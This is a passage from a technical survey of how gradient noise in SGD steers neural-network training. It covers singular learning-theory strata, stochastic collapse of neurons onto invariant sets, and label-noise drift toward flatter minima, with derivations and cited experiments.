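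Cooling has a much stronger effect when the minima differ in λ. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, recounts Hwang's 1980 theorem that if the loss has finitely many separate global minima, all with positive definite Hessians, the weight of each minimum at low temperature is proportional to det(H)^(−1/2). If some of the Hessians are degenerate, Bras conjectures that the most degenerate minima take all the weight. In a direction where the loss rises like the power 2j, samples at temperature τ spread over a distance of about τ^(1/(2j)). Under Bras's conditions these exponents add up to λ, so the total weight of a minimum scales as τ^λ, and the advantage of a lower λ grows without limit as τ falls.

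Separate minima still have barriers between them. Larsson asks what happens when λ changes along one connected set instead. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a constant rank, but their drift hints at the answer. Near a point where a nonzero eigenvalue shrinks to zero, log|H|₊ goes to minus infinity and the drift grows without bound.

### Two valleys that cross

Larsson writes the dynamics in rescaled time u, chosen so that the noise has a fixed strength:

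dw = −n*∇V du + √2 dB.

Here V is the loss, with minimum value zero, and B is Brownian motion. The coefficient n*, which Larsson calls β, is the effective number of examples from the previous section, 2/(Tσ²), so it is large when the noise is weak. The variable u is the SDE time divided by n*.

The earlier loss V = w₁²w₂⁴ belongs to Larsson's family x₁^(2k₁)x₂^(2k₂), with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. Away from the origin, its learning coefficient λ is 1/2 on the w₂-axis and 1/4 on the w₁-axis.

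Start a run on the w₂-axis, at w₂ = b. The loss is about b⁴w₁² there, so w₁ is the fast variable. It settles into a Gaussian with density proportional to exp(−n*b⁴w₁²) and variance 1/(2n*b⁴). The average of n*V is then n*b⁴ times this variance, which is 1/2 whatever the values of b and n*. The force on w₂ is

−n* ∂V/∂w₂ = −4n*V/w₂,

and putting in the average gives

dw₂ ≈ −(2/w₂) du + √2 dB.

The drift points toward the origin and becomes infinite there. It doesn't contain n*, so weaker noise does not remove it.

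This is the equation of a Bessel process. For a whole number δ, a Bessel process is the distance from the origin of a Brownian motion in δ dimensions. This distance drifts outward because there is more room farther out. With noise √2 the drift is (δ − 1)/w, and the formula makes sense for any real δ. For δ below 1 the drift is inward. If δ is between 0 and 1, the process reaches zero and leaves again, but if δ is zero or negative, it stays at zero once it gets there.

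On the w₂-axis, δ − 1 = −2, so δ = −1. On the w₁-axis, where w₂ is the fast variable, the same calculation gives an average n*V of 1/4 and a drift of −2 · (1/4)/w₁, so δ = 1/2.

| Starting axis | λ | Average of n*V | Drift along the axis | Bessel dimension δ | At the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₂-axis | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2/w₂ | −1 | the run never returns to this axis |
| w₁-axis | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/(2w₁) | 1/2 | the run continues on this axis |

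A run that starts on the w₂-axis therefore reaches the origin and then stays on the w₁-axis, moving along it. Its λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 with no change in the loss. In this family, the dimension on an axis is 1 − λ/λ′, where λ is the coefficient on that axis and λ′ the coefficient on the other, so whether the run can leave an axis depends on which of the two learning coefficients is larger.

If the two exponents are equal, as in w₁²w₂², both axes have λ = 1/2 and δ = 0. A run on either axis reaches the origin and stops. The origin has the same λ as the axes but a higher multiplicity, m = 2. This is the simplest case of two basins intersecting at a point, so such a point can attract a run under isotropic noise.

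The limit of large n* does not show how long SGD takes to reach the origin. Starting from w₂ = b, the limiting process takes b²/2 units of u on average, or b²B/(η²σ²) steps of SGD. With the settings that gave n* = 10,000 earlier (η = 0.1, B = 100, σ² = 0.2), a run starting at b = 1 needs about 50,000 steps. With σ² = 10⁻⁶, the noise level of the earlier million-parameter example, it needs ten billion.

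Absorption is exact only in the limit of zero noise. If walls keep the run in the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium distribution at n* = 10,000 still has about 5% of its probability at |w₂| > ½, nearly all of it on the outer parts of the w₂-axis. At n* = 100 million, this falls to about 0.5%. A real run would occasionally return to the less degenerate axis, and would do so less often as the noise weakened.

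### The general case

Larsson's theorem covers any nonnegative real-analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near each point. Within a bounded region, only finitely many pairs (λ, m) occur on the zero set. Larsson divides the zero set into strata, one for each pair, and orders them from less to more singular.

The learning coefficient cannot jump upward in the limit, so if a sequence of points in one stratum converges to a point of the zero set, that point lies in the same stratum or a more singular one. Because Larsson's limiting motion on a stratum has continuous paths, it can leave the stratum only by reaching a more singular point or by leaving the region.

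The zero set can be far more complicated than two crossing lines, so Larsson doesn't write an SDE on it. He works with the Dirichlet form

ℰ(f, g) = ∫ ∇f · ∇g e^(−n*V) dw,

which takes two test functions f and g and determines the whole random process, much as a transition matrix determines a Markov chain. On the stratum with type (λ, m), he shows that

(n*)^λ (log n*)^(1−m) ℰ(f, g) → ∫ ∇f · ∇g dμ,

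where μ is a measure on the stratum. The test functions must vanish near any more singular stratum, and their gradients must run along the stratum. The limiting form corresponds to a random motion with continuous paths on the stratum.

The factor in front is the free energy's λ log n − (m − 1) log log n in exponential form, with n* in place of n. The measure μ gives the variation within the stratum and corresponds to |H|₊^(−1/2) on a smooth valley. In the example, μ has density proportional to |w₂|^(−2) on the w₂-axis. The curvature across this axis is 2w₂⁴, so |H|₊^(−1/2) is also proportional to |w₂|^(−2), and Larsson's result agrees with that of Li and colleagues where both apply. On the w₁-axis the whole Hessian is zero, so |H|₊ cannot determine the density. There the density is |w₁|^(−1/2), which comes from the fourth-order growth of the loss.

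The total weight near the origin also differs between the axes. The integral of |w₁|^(−1/2) near zero is finite, but that of |w₂|^(−2) is infinite. For the general case, Larsson uses resolution of singularities, which changes coordinates so that V becomes a product of powers. In those coordinates, the integral of the density near another component of the zero set is finite if that component has a higher λ and infinite if it has a lower λ. At equal λ the integral diverges logarithmically, and the crossing has a higher m. Larsson interprets an infinite weight as a drift strong enough to trap the run, though he calls this link heuristic.

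The result also extends beyond the theorem's setting to connected sets of local minima, provided the region contains no point with lower loss. Weight decay multiplies μ by a Gaussian factor, which adds a pull toward smaller parameters. This pull is bounded in any bounded region, so the unbounded drift still dominates near a more singular stratum.

### A run need not reach the lowest λ

Larsson expects the limiting motion to descend through more and more singular strata and end in the deepest one that it can reach by moving along the zero set. Even so, it can end somewhere the Bayesian posterior would not. Consider

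V = w₁²(w₂ − 1)⁴(w₂ + 1)⁶.

The zero set consists of the vertical line w₁ = 0, with learning coefficient λ = 1/2, and two lines that cross it, w₂ = 1 with λ = 1/4 and w₂ = −1 with λ = 1/6. A run started at the origin moves along the vertical line, where the drift pulls it toward both crossings. In the limiting motion, it reaches w₂ = −1 first with probability 21/32 and w₂ = 1 first with probability 11/32. So in about a third of runs, the walk enters the line with λ = 1/4 and stays there, because the only other line it meets is the vertical one, which is less singular.

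In a bounded region, the Boltzmann distribution with large n* instead gives nearly all its weight to the line with λ = 1/6. The odds in favour of this line grow only like (n*)^(1/12), which is about 2 at n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors. At finite n*, a run can also escape from w₂ = 1 because there is no loss barrier along the vertical line, and if it continues for long enough, the share of time it spends in each region will match that region's Boltzmann weight. Isotropic noise therefore favours lower λ for the same geometric reason as the posterior, but over a limited time the starting point and chance also affect which low-λ set a run finds.

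### What remains to prove

Larsson's theorem gives the limit of the Dirichlet form for suitable test functions on each stratum. This identifies a candidate for the limiting motion, but proving that runs with finite n* approach it in distribution (weak convergence) would require a stronger kind of convergence of the forms. Larsson also leaves open how to join the motions on different strata into one process. In the general case, the passage from a less singular to a more singular stratum, which matters most for the comparison with SGD, is therefore well supported but not proved. He writes that it is natural to expect μ to give infinite weight to every neighbourhood of a more singular point, but he has not proved that either.

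His method requires real-analyticity. Networks with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) have kinks in their loss, so they would need a separate theory.

The noise assumption is the bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to SGD. The theorem covers isotropic noise, as in SGLD, and the method does not immediately extend to noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. Larsson singles out that case as particularly interesting, and it is the closest to SGD with label noise at zero loss. Isotropic noise moves a run both along and across the flat directions, and both effects matter in the w₁²w₂⁴ example. At a zero-loss point, label noise has no component along the flat directions and produces a different drift, toward a smaller Hessian trace. Ordinary minibatch noise vanishes in every direction at such a point.

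Larsson's theorem concerns the λ of the training loss, whereas Watanabe's results on generalization concern the λ of the population loss. The two can differ even in a linear model. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is always 0, and the only training input is (1, 1). The training loss ½(w₁ + w₂)² is zero on a whole line, with λ = 1/2 at every point. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently in the population, the population loss has its only minimum at the origin, where λ = 1. Isotropic noise spreads a run evenly along the line, without concentrating it at the origin.

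Large networks have a similar problem. With 10,000 training examples, the training loss has λ = 5,000 at every solution where the output gradients are linearly independent, whatever the true relation between inputs and answers. The training λ is lower only where the gradients are linearly dependent. Larsson calls finding a rigorous connection between the two kinds of singularity an interesting problem. Without that connection, his theorem can explain why noisy training would move toward degenerate solutions of the training loss, but not why those solutions should generalize.

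## The view that vanishing noise traps SGD in simpler subnetworks

Under isotropic noise, a run can always leave a degenerate region. Minibatch noise, however, vanishes at zero loss. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stochastic Collapse* that part of it also fades at many points where the loss is well above zero and the network acts like a smaller one. They argue that this fading attracts SGD to such points, sometimes strongly enough to hold a run at a local maximum of the loss, and they call the effect stochastic collapse.

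### Sets that SGD cannot leave

An invariant set is a set of parameters that SGD never leaves once inside, regardless of the minibatches, learning rate or batch size. A single zero-loss point is a trivial example. Chen and colleagues study two less trivial kinds, which exist in nearly all networks.

In one kind, a neuron has vanished, meaning that its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the activation function satisfies σ(0) = 0, as tanh, ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) do, the neuron outputs zero on every input. The gradient of an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, and the gradient of an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weights, so both are zero for every example. The neuron therefore stays at zero while the rest of the network keeps training.

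In the other kind, two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Their gradients are then equal on every example, so they remain identical. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has 300 sets with a vanished neuron and 14,850 sets with an identical pair.

Both kinds come from reflection symmetry. Swapping two neurons of a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. In parameter space the swap is a reflection Q, and its mirror is the set where the two neurons are identical. Since the swap preserves every example's loss, ℓᵢ(Qw) = ℓᵢ(w). Differentiating this at a point on the mirror, where Qw = w, gives

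Q∇ℓᵢ(w) = ∇ℓᵢ(w).

So each gradient lies in the mirror, and every step of SGD stays in it. This is the many-dimensional version of the fact that an even function has zero slope at zero. The symmetry has to hold for each example, because if only the average loss were symmetric, the noise could still push SGD off the mirror.

For a vanished neuron, the reflection flips the sign of all the neuron's weights and its bias. With an odd activation such as tanh, the sign changes cancel exactly. With other activations the symmetry is only approximate, but near the mirror the neuron's contribution is a product of small incoming and outgoing weights, so flipping the signs changes the loss only at second order. This change is too small to give the gradient a component pointing off the mirror.

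*Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that in generic two-layer networks, symmetries generate all the invariant manifolds that the architecture creates. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's, make the condition for invariance stricter, because the neurons they join must vanish, or match, together.

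ReLU networks also have dead neurons whose weights are not small. If a neuron's input is negative for every example, its output and gradients are zero. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that inactive neurons receive zero gradient throughout training, so they stay inactive. The parameters that make a neuron inactive fill a region with nonzero volume, so one large step can land there without any attraction. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), dead neurons accumulated in a ResNet-18 image classifier trained with Adam on CIFAR-10. More neurons died at high learning rates and under stronger regularization, and few recovered. A count of dead neurons alone is therefore not evidence of stochastic collapse.

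### Noise proportional to the distance

To see how fading noise can attract a run, take a single parameter θ with the invariant set at θ = 0. Both the gradient and the noise are zero at the set, and in the simplest case both grow in proportion to θ:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW.

This equation is geometric Brownian motion. If μ is positive, the loss decreases as θ moves away from zero, so without noise θ would grow exponentially.

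Over a short time dt, θ is multiplied by 1 + x, where x has mean μdt and variance ζ²dt. Since log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, the logarithm changes on average by (μ − ½ζ²)dt, and so

d log θ = (μ − ½ζ²) dt + ζ dW.

The noise adds a drift of −½ζ² to log θ. If μ < ½ζ², log θ drifts to minus infinity, so θ shrinks toward zero even though the loss pushes it outward. The same thing happens to a gambler whose money is multiplied at each bet by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one win and one loss together leave 90% of the money. The average of θ over all runs still grows like e^(μt) because a few runs become very large.

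Chen and colleagues call an invariant set stochastically attractive if, for any distance and any probability below 1, a run that starts close enough to the set has at least that probability of always staying within that distance. For geometric Brownian motion, a run that starts at θ₀ has probability (θ₀/ε)^(1 − 2μ/ζ²) of ever reaching a larger distance ε. With μ = 1 and ζ = 2, a run that starts at ε/100 has a 10% chance of ever reaching ε. The definition does not guarantee that a run starting far away will come close to the set.

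For a general loss in one dimension, let D(θ) = ½TΣ(θ). The set is invariant, so L′(0) = 0 and D(0) = 0, and D′(0) = 0 because D cannot be negative. Close to the set, then, the drift is −L″(0)θ and the noise variance is D″(0)θ². This is geometric Brownian motion with μ = −L″(0) and ζ² = D″(0). Chen and colleagues prove that, provided D″(0) > 0, the set is attractive if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and not attractive if the sum is negative. At exactly zero, higher derivatives decide.

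The criterion is easier to interpret in terms of single examples. Let hᵢ be the curvature of example i's loss at the set. The gradient on that example is about hᵢθ, so Σ is about Var(h)θ² and the condition becomes

mean(h) + ½T Var(h) > 0.

Suppose half the examples have curvature 9 and half have −11. The average loss has curvature −1, so zero is a local maximum, but the variance is 100 and the maximum attracts SGD when T exceeds 0.02. We can check this directly with a batch size of 1. One step on each kind of example multiplies θ by (1 − 9η)(1 + 11η) = 1 + 2η − 99η², which is below 1 when η exceeds 0.0202. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies saddle points where the noise vanishes and gives the exact discrete-time condition, which is that the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative.

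The requirement D″(0) > 0 means that the curvature must differ between examples. It excludes some strongly degenerate points, such as w = 0 in the earlier w⁴ example, where every hᵢ is zero. The theorem applies there only with label noise, which adds a random term proportional to w to the gradient.

### Collapse onto a local maximum

Chen and colleagues illustrate collapse with the double-well loss L = ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at θ = ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise proportional to θ, the dynamics are

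dθ = (μθ − θ³) dt + ζθ dW.

A run that starts positive stays positive, so it is enough to find the stationary density p(θ) for θ > 0. At equilibrium the probability that the drift carries must balance the probability that the noise spreads:

(μθ − θ³) p = ½ d/dθ (ζ²θ² p).

Writing q = θ²p and dividing by ½ζ²q gives

q′/q = (2μ/ζ²)/θ − 2θ/ζ².

Integrating, and dividing by θ² again, gives

p(θ) ∝ θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) exp(−θ²/ζ²).

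Near zero this is a power of θ, and its integral is finite only if the power exceeds −1, which requires ζ² < 2μ. When ζ² ≥ 2μ, the integral diverges at zero and all the probability collapses onto θ = 0, the local maximum of the loss between the wells. This threshold agrees with the general criterion, since L″(0) = −μ and D″(0) = ζ².

Chen and colleagues print a potential whose logarithm has the coefficient 2μ/ζ² − 2, but the derivation gives μ − ζ². The printed coefficient appears to be a slip, because only μ − ζ² reproduces the threshold that they state and observe, which is ζ = 1.73 for their value μ = 1.5.

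| ζ | Power of θ in the density | Where runs end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 298 | close to the minima at ±1.22 |
| 1 | 1 | spread out, most often near ±0.71 |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | spread out, most often near 0 |
| 2.5 | −1.52 | at 0 |

The most probable position moves inward as √(μ − ζ²) and reaches zero at ζ² = μ, well before the full collapse. Isotropic noise can't move it there, because its density, exp(−2L/(Tσ²)), dips at the local maximum of the loss at every noise level.

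In simulations with 10,000 runs at each of 50 noise levels, the share of runs that finished within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero rose abruptly at the predicted threshold. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* had already described this convergence to a local maximum in constructed problems and treated it as a failure of SGD. Chen and colleagues interpret it more favorably, because in a network the local maximum can be a simpler model.

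### From one neuron to many weights

The smallest network with a vanishing neuron is f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), with one input and one output. Chen and colleagues train it on the squared loss with label noise of amplitude ζ. The product ηζ² plays the role that ζ² had in the double well, and corresponds to Tδ² in the earlier notation for label noise.

Take σ′(0) = 1, and let a be the mean of x² and c the mean of xy over the data. Near zero the sum p = w₁ + w₂ and the difference q = w₁ − w₂ each follow a geometric Brownian motion:

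dp = cp dt + √(aηζ²) p dB,

dq = −cq dt − √(aηζ²) q dB.

Both collapse if |c| < ½aηζ², which is the condition

|Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ² < ½ηζ².

For other activations, σ′(0) multiplies the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the absolute slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, so the neuron vanishes when that slope is too small relative to the noise. Chen and colleagues simulated the model on 32 points with a slope of about 1 and saw a sudden transition at the predicted noise level. Strong enough noise therefore removes a neuron that is clearly needed to fit the data.

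If the slope is zero, any amount of label noise removes the neuron. The loss near the origin is then proportional to w₁²w₂², which gives the two crossing valleys from Larsson's analysis, and the run ends where they cross. For a linear neuron this holds from any starting point. Chen and colleagues show that w₁² − w₂² decays as e^(−ηζ²t) whatever values the noise takes, so a run cannot stay on one axis away from the origin. In this example, label noise therefore selects the same point as isotropic noise, the crossing, which has the higher multiplicity.

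Real neurons have hundreds of weights, which makes trapping harder. Let r be the distance from the invariant set, and suppose the noise has strength ζr in each of k perpendicular directions. Sideways kicks increase the distance, and log r drifts at the rate

μ + ½(k − 2)ζ².

When k = 1, this reduces to the earlier result. When k = 2, the noise has no net effect on log r, and when k is 3 or more, it pushes the run outward. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, likewise conclude that isotropic transverse noise alone traps a run only when k is below 2. When k is 2 or more, the curvature of the loss or weight decay must pull the run inward, or the noise must act mostly along the line between the run and the set.

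The condition that Chen and colleagues prove for many dimensions has the same trade-off. For every unit vector v perpendicular to the set, the function

L + vᵀDv − ½ tr D⊥

must curve upward along v, with a small margin, where D⊥ is the part of D perpendicular to the set. The noise along v must also have positive curvature. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it in a deep network would require the noise in all these directions, which Chen and colleagues don't measure.

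Ramachandran and Sra also repair a step in the proof that the SDE preserves flat (affine) invariant sets. The original proof assumes that the square root of the noise covariance changes at a bounded rate with the parameters, but this can fail where the noise vanishes. They replace the square root with a different factor of the covariance, built from the per-example gradients, and the result still holds.

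### Counting neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU has additional symmetries that would complicate the count. To count a layer's independent neurons, they first discarded vanishing ones, whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the layer's largest norm. They then joined the weights of each remaining neuron into one vector and grouped neurons by the distance

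2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²).

The cutoff for a group was a distance of 0.1, while two unrelated neurons have a distance of about 2. For vectors of equal length, the cutoff corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95, which is strict for vectors with so many entries.

Many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. When Chen and colleagues sorted neurons by their incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same groups, as expected near an invariant set. Other layers showed little collapse. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that collapse removes surplus capacity.

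Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. Changing the batch size had an irregular effect, although in the theory the learning rate η and batch size B matter only through their ratio η/B. Chen and colleagues conjecture that sampling without replacement and random changes to the input images cause this irregularity.

Weight decay is another possible explanation. All these runs used a decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. With these settings, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e^50 in 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but only by e^5 at 0.01, regardless of batch size. Weight decay alone could therefore explain why the learning rate had a clear effect and the batch size had no consistent one. A run without weight decay would help to separate the two explanations.

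Their label-noise experiments are better evidence for the role of noise, because the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps stayed fixed. Replacing a larger share of labels with random wrong ones at each step left fewer independent neurons. But wrong labels also weaken the signal in the data, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of noise.

Chen and colleagues use collapse to explain why training longer at a high learning rate improves accuracy after the rate drops. They trained at 0.1 and switched to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet the networks that switched later reached higher final accuracy. They also had fewer independent neurons at the switch. This fits the explanation, but final accuracy and the number of independent neurons both changed with training time, and no experiment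 prevented the collapse to see whether the benefit disappeared.

### Signals that a noisy student never learns

The link between collapse and generalization is clearest in a linear model. A teacher multiplies each input by a fixed low-rank matrix and adds random errors to the outputs, and the student is a two-layer linear network with weight matrix W₂W₁. Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the label noise is aligned with the singular vectors of the data's input–output covariance, and that the initialization has the same alignment and is balanced between the two layers.

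Each singular value of the student then evolves independently. Write s for a singular value in the data, ŝ for the matching one in the student, and w = √ŝ for the contribution of each layer. The result is the double well again, with s in place of μ:

dw = (sw − w³) dt + √(ηζ²) w dB.

If s is below ½ηζ², w collapses to zero and the student never learns that component. If s is larger, the stationary distribution of ŝ is a gamma distribution with mean s − ½ηζ², so label noise reduces the learned singular value by ½ηζ² on average. The smallest singular values in the data mostly reflect the random errors, so removing them lowers the test error.

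Collapse in this model can reverse if the learning rate later falls. The threshold falls with it, and every component above the new threshold starts to grow back. Near zero, w grows at a typical rate of s − ½ηζ². If collapse has reduced w to 10⁻²⁰, w takes about 46 units of time to return to order 1 at a net rate of 1, and 460 at a net rate of 0.1. The student therefore recovers the strongest components first, and its advantage depends on stopping training before the weak ones return. In an experiment with 64 inputs and outputs and a teacher of rank 8, students with more noise in the high-rate phase generalized better after the learning rate dropped.

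*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), reaches a different conclusion in a similar model. With fresh data in every batch and no label noise, the noise along each component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then decays to zero. The stationary distribution is the same as for gradient descent without noise. SGD changes how long each component takes to learn, but the network still learns them in order from strongest to weakest. With label noise, they find that the stationary distribution is approximately Boltzmann.

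The two results differ because they involve different kinds of noise. For a single component with Gaussian inputs and no label noise, the per-example curvature at w = 0 is −sx², with mean −s and variance 2s², so the collapse criterion becomes Ts > 1. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 100, this requires s above 1,000. Minibatch noise therefore removes strong signals more easily than weak ones, whereas label noise has a fixed size and removes weak signals first. Chen and colleagues found that smaller batches improved generalization in their linear student even without fresh label noise, but the student's 64 inputs could not fit 1,024 randomly perturbed outputs, and the remaining errors kept the minibatch noise from vanishing. In a network that can fit all its training data, this noise vanishes as the loss falls, so any collapse it causes has to happen before then.

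Corlouer and colleagues also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) on convolutional networks and transformers. When every batch contained fresh data, starting with high noise and then lowering it led to the same solution as using low noise throughout. This is hard to reconcile with early collapse having a lasting effect, although Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on a fixed dataset for many passes.

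### How near-duplicates form and persist

Ramachandran and Sra study the order in which neurons merge. In a six-neuron network trained with label noise, neurons merged one after another, then separated when the task changed. They also tested a trapping condition, similar to the one above but adapted to AdamW (Adam with weight decay), on pairs of units in a Transformer learning modular arithmetic. The condition held at 50 to 62% of checkpoints. This is only modest support for trapping, because their theorem requires the condition to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the set.

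Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a different mechanism for ReLU neurons in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*. They train two neurons on a task that aligns them, then on one that rewards separating them. Gradient flow separates the neurons after a delay of about 8.5% of the time spent on the first task. If the first task lasts longer than a multiple of log(B/η), SGD fails to separate them for a time exponential in 1/η.

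When the angle φ between the two neurons is small, only a fraction φ/π of inputs activate one neuron but not the other, and only those inputs drive the neurons apart. On all other inputs, both neurons receive the same random linear update, and weight decay shrinks the difference between them. If the weight decay is 0.05, the expected number of separating inputs that SGD ever draws is about Bφ/(0.05πη). With B = 16, η = 0.001 and φ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.1, so in most runs SGD never draws one.

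The population loss has a curvature of about −0.59 in the direction that separates the neurons, while the curvature on a typical single example is +0.05, from weight decay alone. The population curvature is not the average of the per-example curvatures here because ReLU has a kink. Weight decay brings the neurons together, and they stay together because inputs that would separate them are rare, so near-duplicate ReLU neurons need not be a sign that gradient noise attracted them. The guarantee covers only starting points with a total probability of about 1% under Gaussian initialization. For a first task of fixed length, SGD with small enough steps separates the neurons, as gradient flow does.

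Collapse can also be harmful when the data change. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) links growing shares of dead and duplicated units to a network's declining ability to learn new tasks. Normalization layers reduced both shares, but once units became exact duplicates, neither SGD nor Adam could separate them.

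## Label noise moves SGD along zero-loss solutions toward a smaller Hessian trace

Collapse needs noise, but ordinary minibatch noise vanishes at a solution with zero training loss. SGD therefore stops at the first such solution it reaches, so the result depends on where it started. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows this with small ReLU networks that fit 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, five runs of SGD from random starting points gave five quite different curves through the points. With label noise, ten runs all gave simple curves, with straight segments wherever neighbouring points lay on a line. In one run, the training loss quickly fell close to zero, and the fitted curve kept getting shorter long afterward.

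### A push from jitter across the valley

Take the valley from the isotropic case, with loss ½h(x)y² and zero loss wherever y = 0. To add label noise we need a model behind the loss, so let the output be g(x)y with g = √h, and let the only training example have target 0. At each step the label is +δ or −δ with equal probability, and SGD moves the parameters by

y ← (1 − ηh)y ± ηδg,

x ← x − ½ηh′y² ± ηδg′y.

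In the first equation, the label error kicks y off the valley floor and the loss pulls it back. The variance s of y stops changing when s = (1 − ηh)²s + η²δ²h, which gives

s = ηδ²/(2 − ηh) ≈ ½ηδ².

For a small learning rate, the spread of y doesn't depend on h. Steeper walls pull y back harder, but the label error also pushes it harder there, and the two effects cancel. With isotropic noise, by contrast, the spread was narrower where the walls were steeper.

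The second equation turns this jitter into motion along the valley through the same slope ½h′y² as under isotropic noise. The coefficient h′ is a third derivative of the loss, taken twice across the valley and once along it. Because y enters squared, jitter to either side pushes x the same way. Replacing y² by its average gives a movement per step of

−½ηh′ · ½ηδ² = −¼η²δ²h′.

The only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian on the floor is h, so tr H = h and x slides toward a smaller trace.

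The last term, ±ηδg′y, averages to zero because the sign of the new label error is independent of y. Its variance is of order η³ per step, so over 1/η² steps it moves x randomly by about √η. Over the same steps, the push moves x by an amount that doesn't shrink with η. For small learning rates, x therefore moves nearly deterministically along the valley.

A two-parameter model gives the same rate without any averaging over the jitter. Let the output be uv and the target 1, so the zero-loss solutions form a valley along the hyperbola uv = 1. On this valley tr H = u² + v², which is smallest at u = v = 1 and u = v = −1. One step of SGD multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r is the residual, including the label error. Near the valley r² is about δ², so the imbalance decays like e^(−η²δ²k) after k steps. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a run near u = 2, v = ½ returns to the valley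 within a few dozen steps after a perturbation, but needs 40,000 steps to reduce the imbalance by a factor of e.

### From a local result to a limiting flow

Blanc and colleagues proved the first general result, that a point with zero training error attracts SGD with label noise if and only if it is a local minimum, among zero-error points, of the average squared norm of the output gradient, ‖∇fᵢ‖². When the residuals are zero, this average equals tr H. The analysis is local. Li and colleagues point out that it follows SGD for about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the parameters move by about η^(0.4), a distance that vanishes as η goes to zero.

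Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many local analyses into a global one. They show that SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on L + Tδ²R, where T = η/B as before and

R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηhᵢ/2) = Σ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + …),

summed over the Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ. For a small learning rate R is ¼ tr H. The correction comes from the factor 2 − ηh in the jitter above, and it penalizes the sharpest directions most. An eigenvalue with ηh = 1 costs 39% more than h/4, and one with ηh = 1.8 costs about two and a half times as much.

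The theorem shows that a run started near zero loss comes close, within a polynomial number of steps, to a point where the regularized loss is nearly stationary, though this point need not be the flattest solution. The theorem assumes only a bound on the loss in terms of its gradient, which every analytic loss satisfies on a bounded region, so the solutions need not form a smooth surface.

Damian and colleagues also tested the drift in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from networks that classified every training image correctly but generalized badly, then added label noise by flipping each label with probability 0.2. One network started at 76% test accuracy and climbed to the level that ordinary SGD reaches from random weights. Another, deliberately built to generalize badly, started at 48% and came within about one percentage point of that level. Starting at fitted solutions separates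 the drift from the earlier part of training, so this is the cleanest experiment on the effect in a real network. The Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose, but both changed steadily with training time, so the correlation doesn't show that the smaller trace caused the better accuracy.

The theory needs some adapting for classification, because the usual cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights. Flipping labels at random creates one. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.2, the expected loss is lowest when the margin for the correct class is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, so the fitted solutions again form a valley at finite outputs.

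Li and colleagues describe the whole path instead of its stationary points. Their general theorem, which also gave the log-determinant drift under isotropic noise, splits the noise into a part along the valley and a part across it. Noise along the valley survives as random motion. Noise across it contributes only through a drift. Label noise lies entirely across the valley, so no randomness is left in the limit. As η goes to zero, the position of SGD after t/η² steps converges in distribution to the solution of

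dY/dt = −(δ²/4) ∇ tr H(Y),

where the gradient runs along the surface of solutions and a batch size of B divides the right-hand side by B. This is the two-parameter result for any number of parameters.

The movement toward a smaller Hessian trace happens over 1/η² steps, but the usual SDE is guaranteed to track SGD for only about 1/η steps, as Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* The limit theorem therefore has to start from the discrete updates.

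The theorem also needs the constant-rank assumption to separate the time scales. Jitter in a direction with eigenvalue h settles in about 1/(ηh) steps, and the derivation replaces it with its settled average. Where h approaches zero, the slow motion moves on before the jitter settles.

### Noise that differs between outputs

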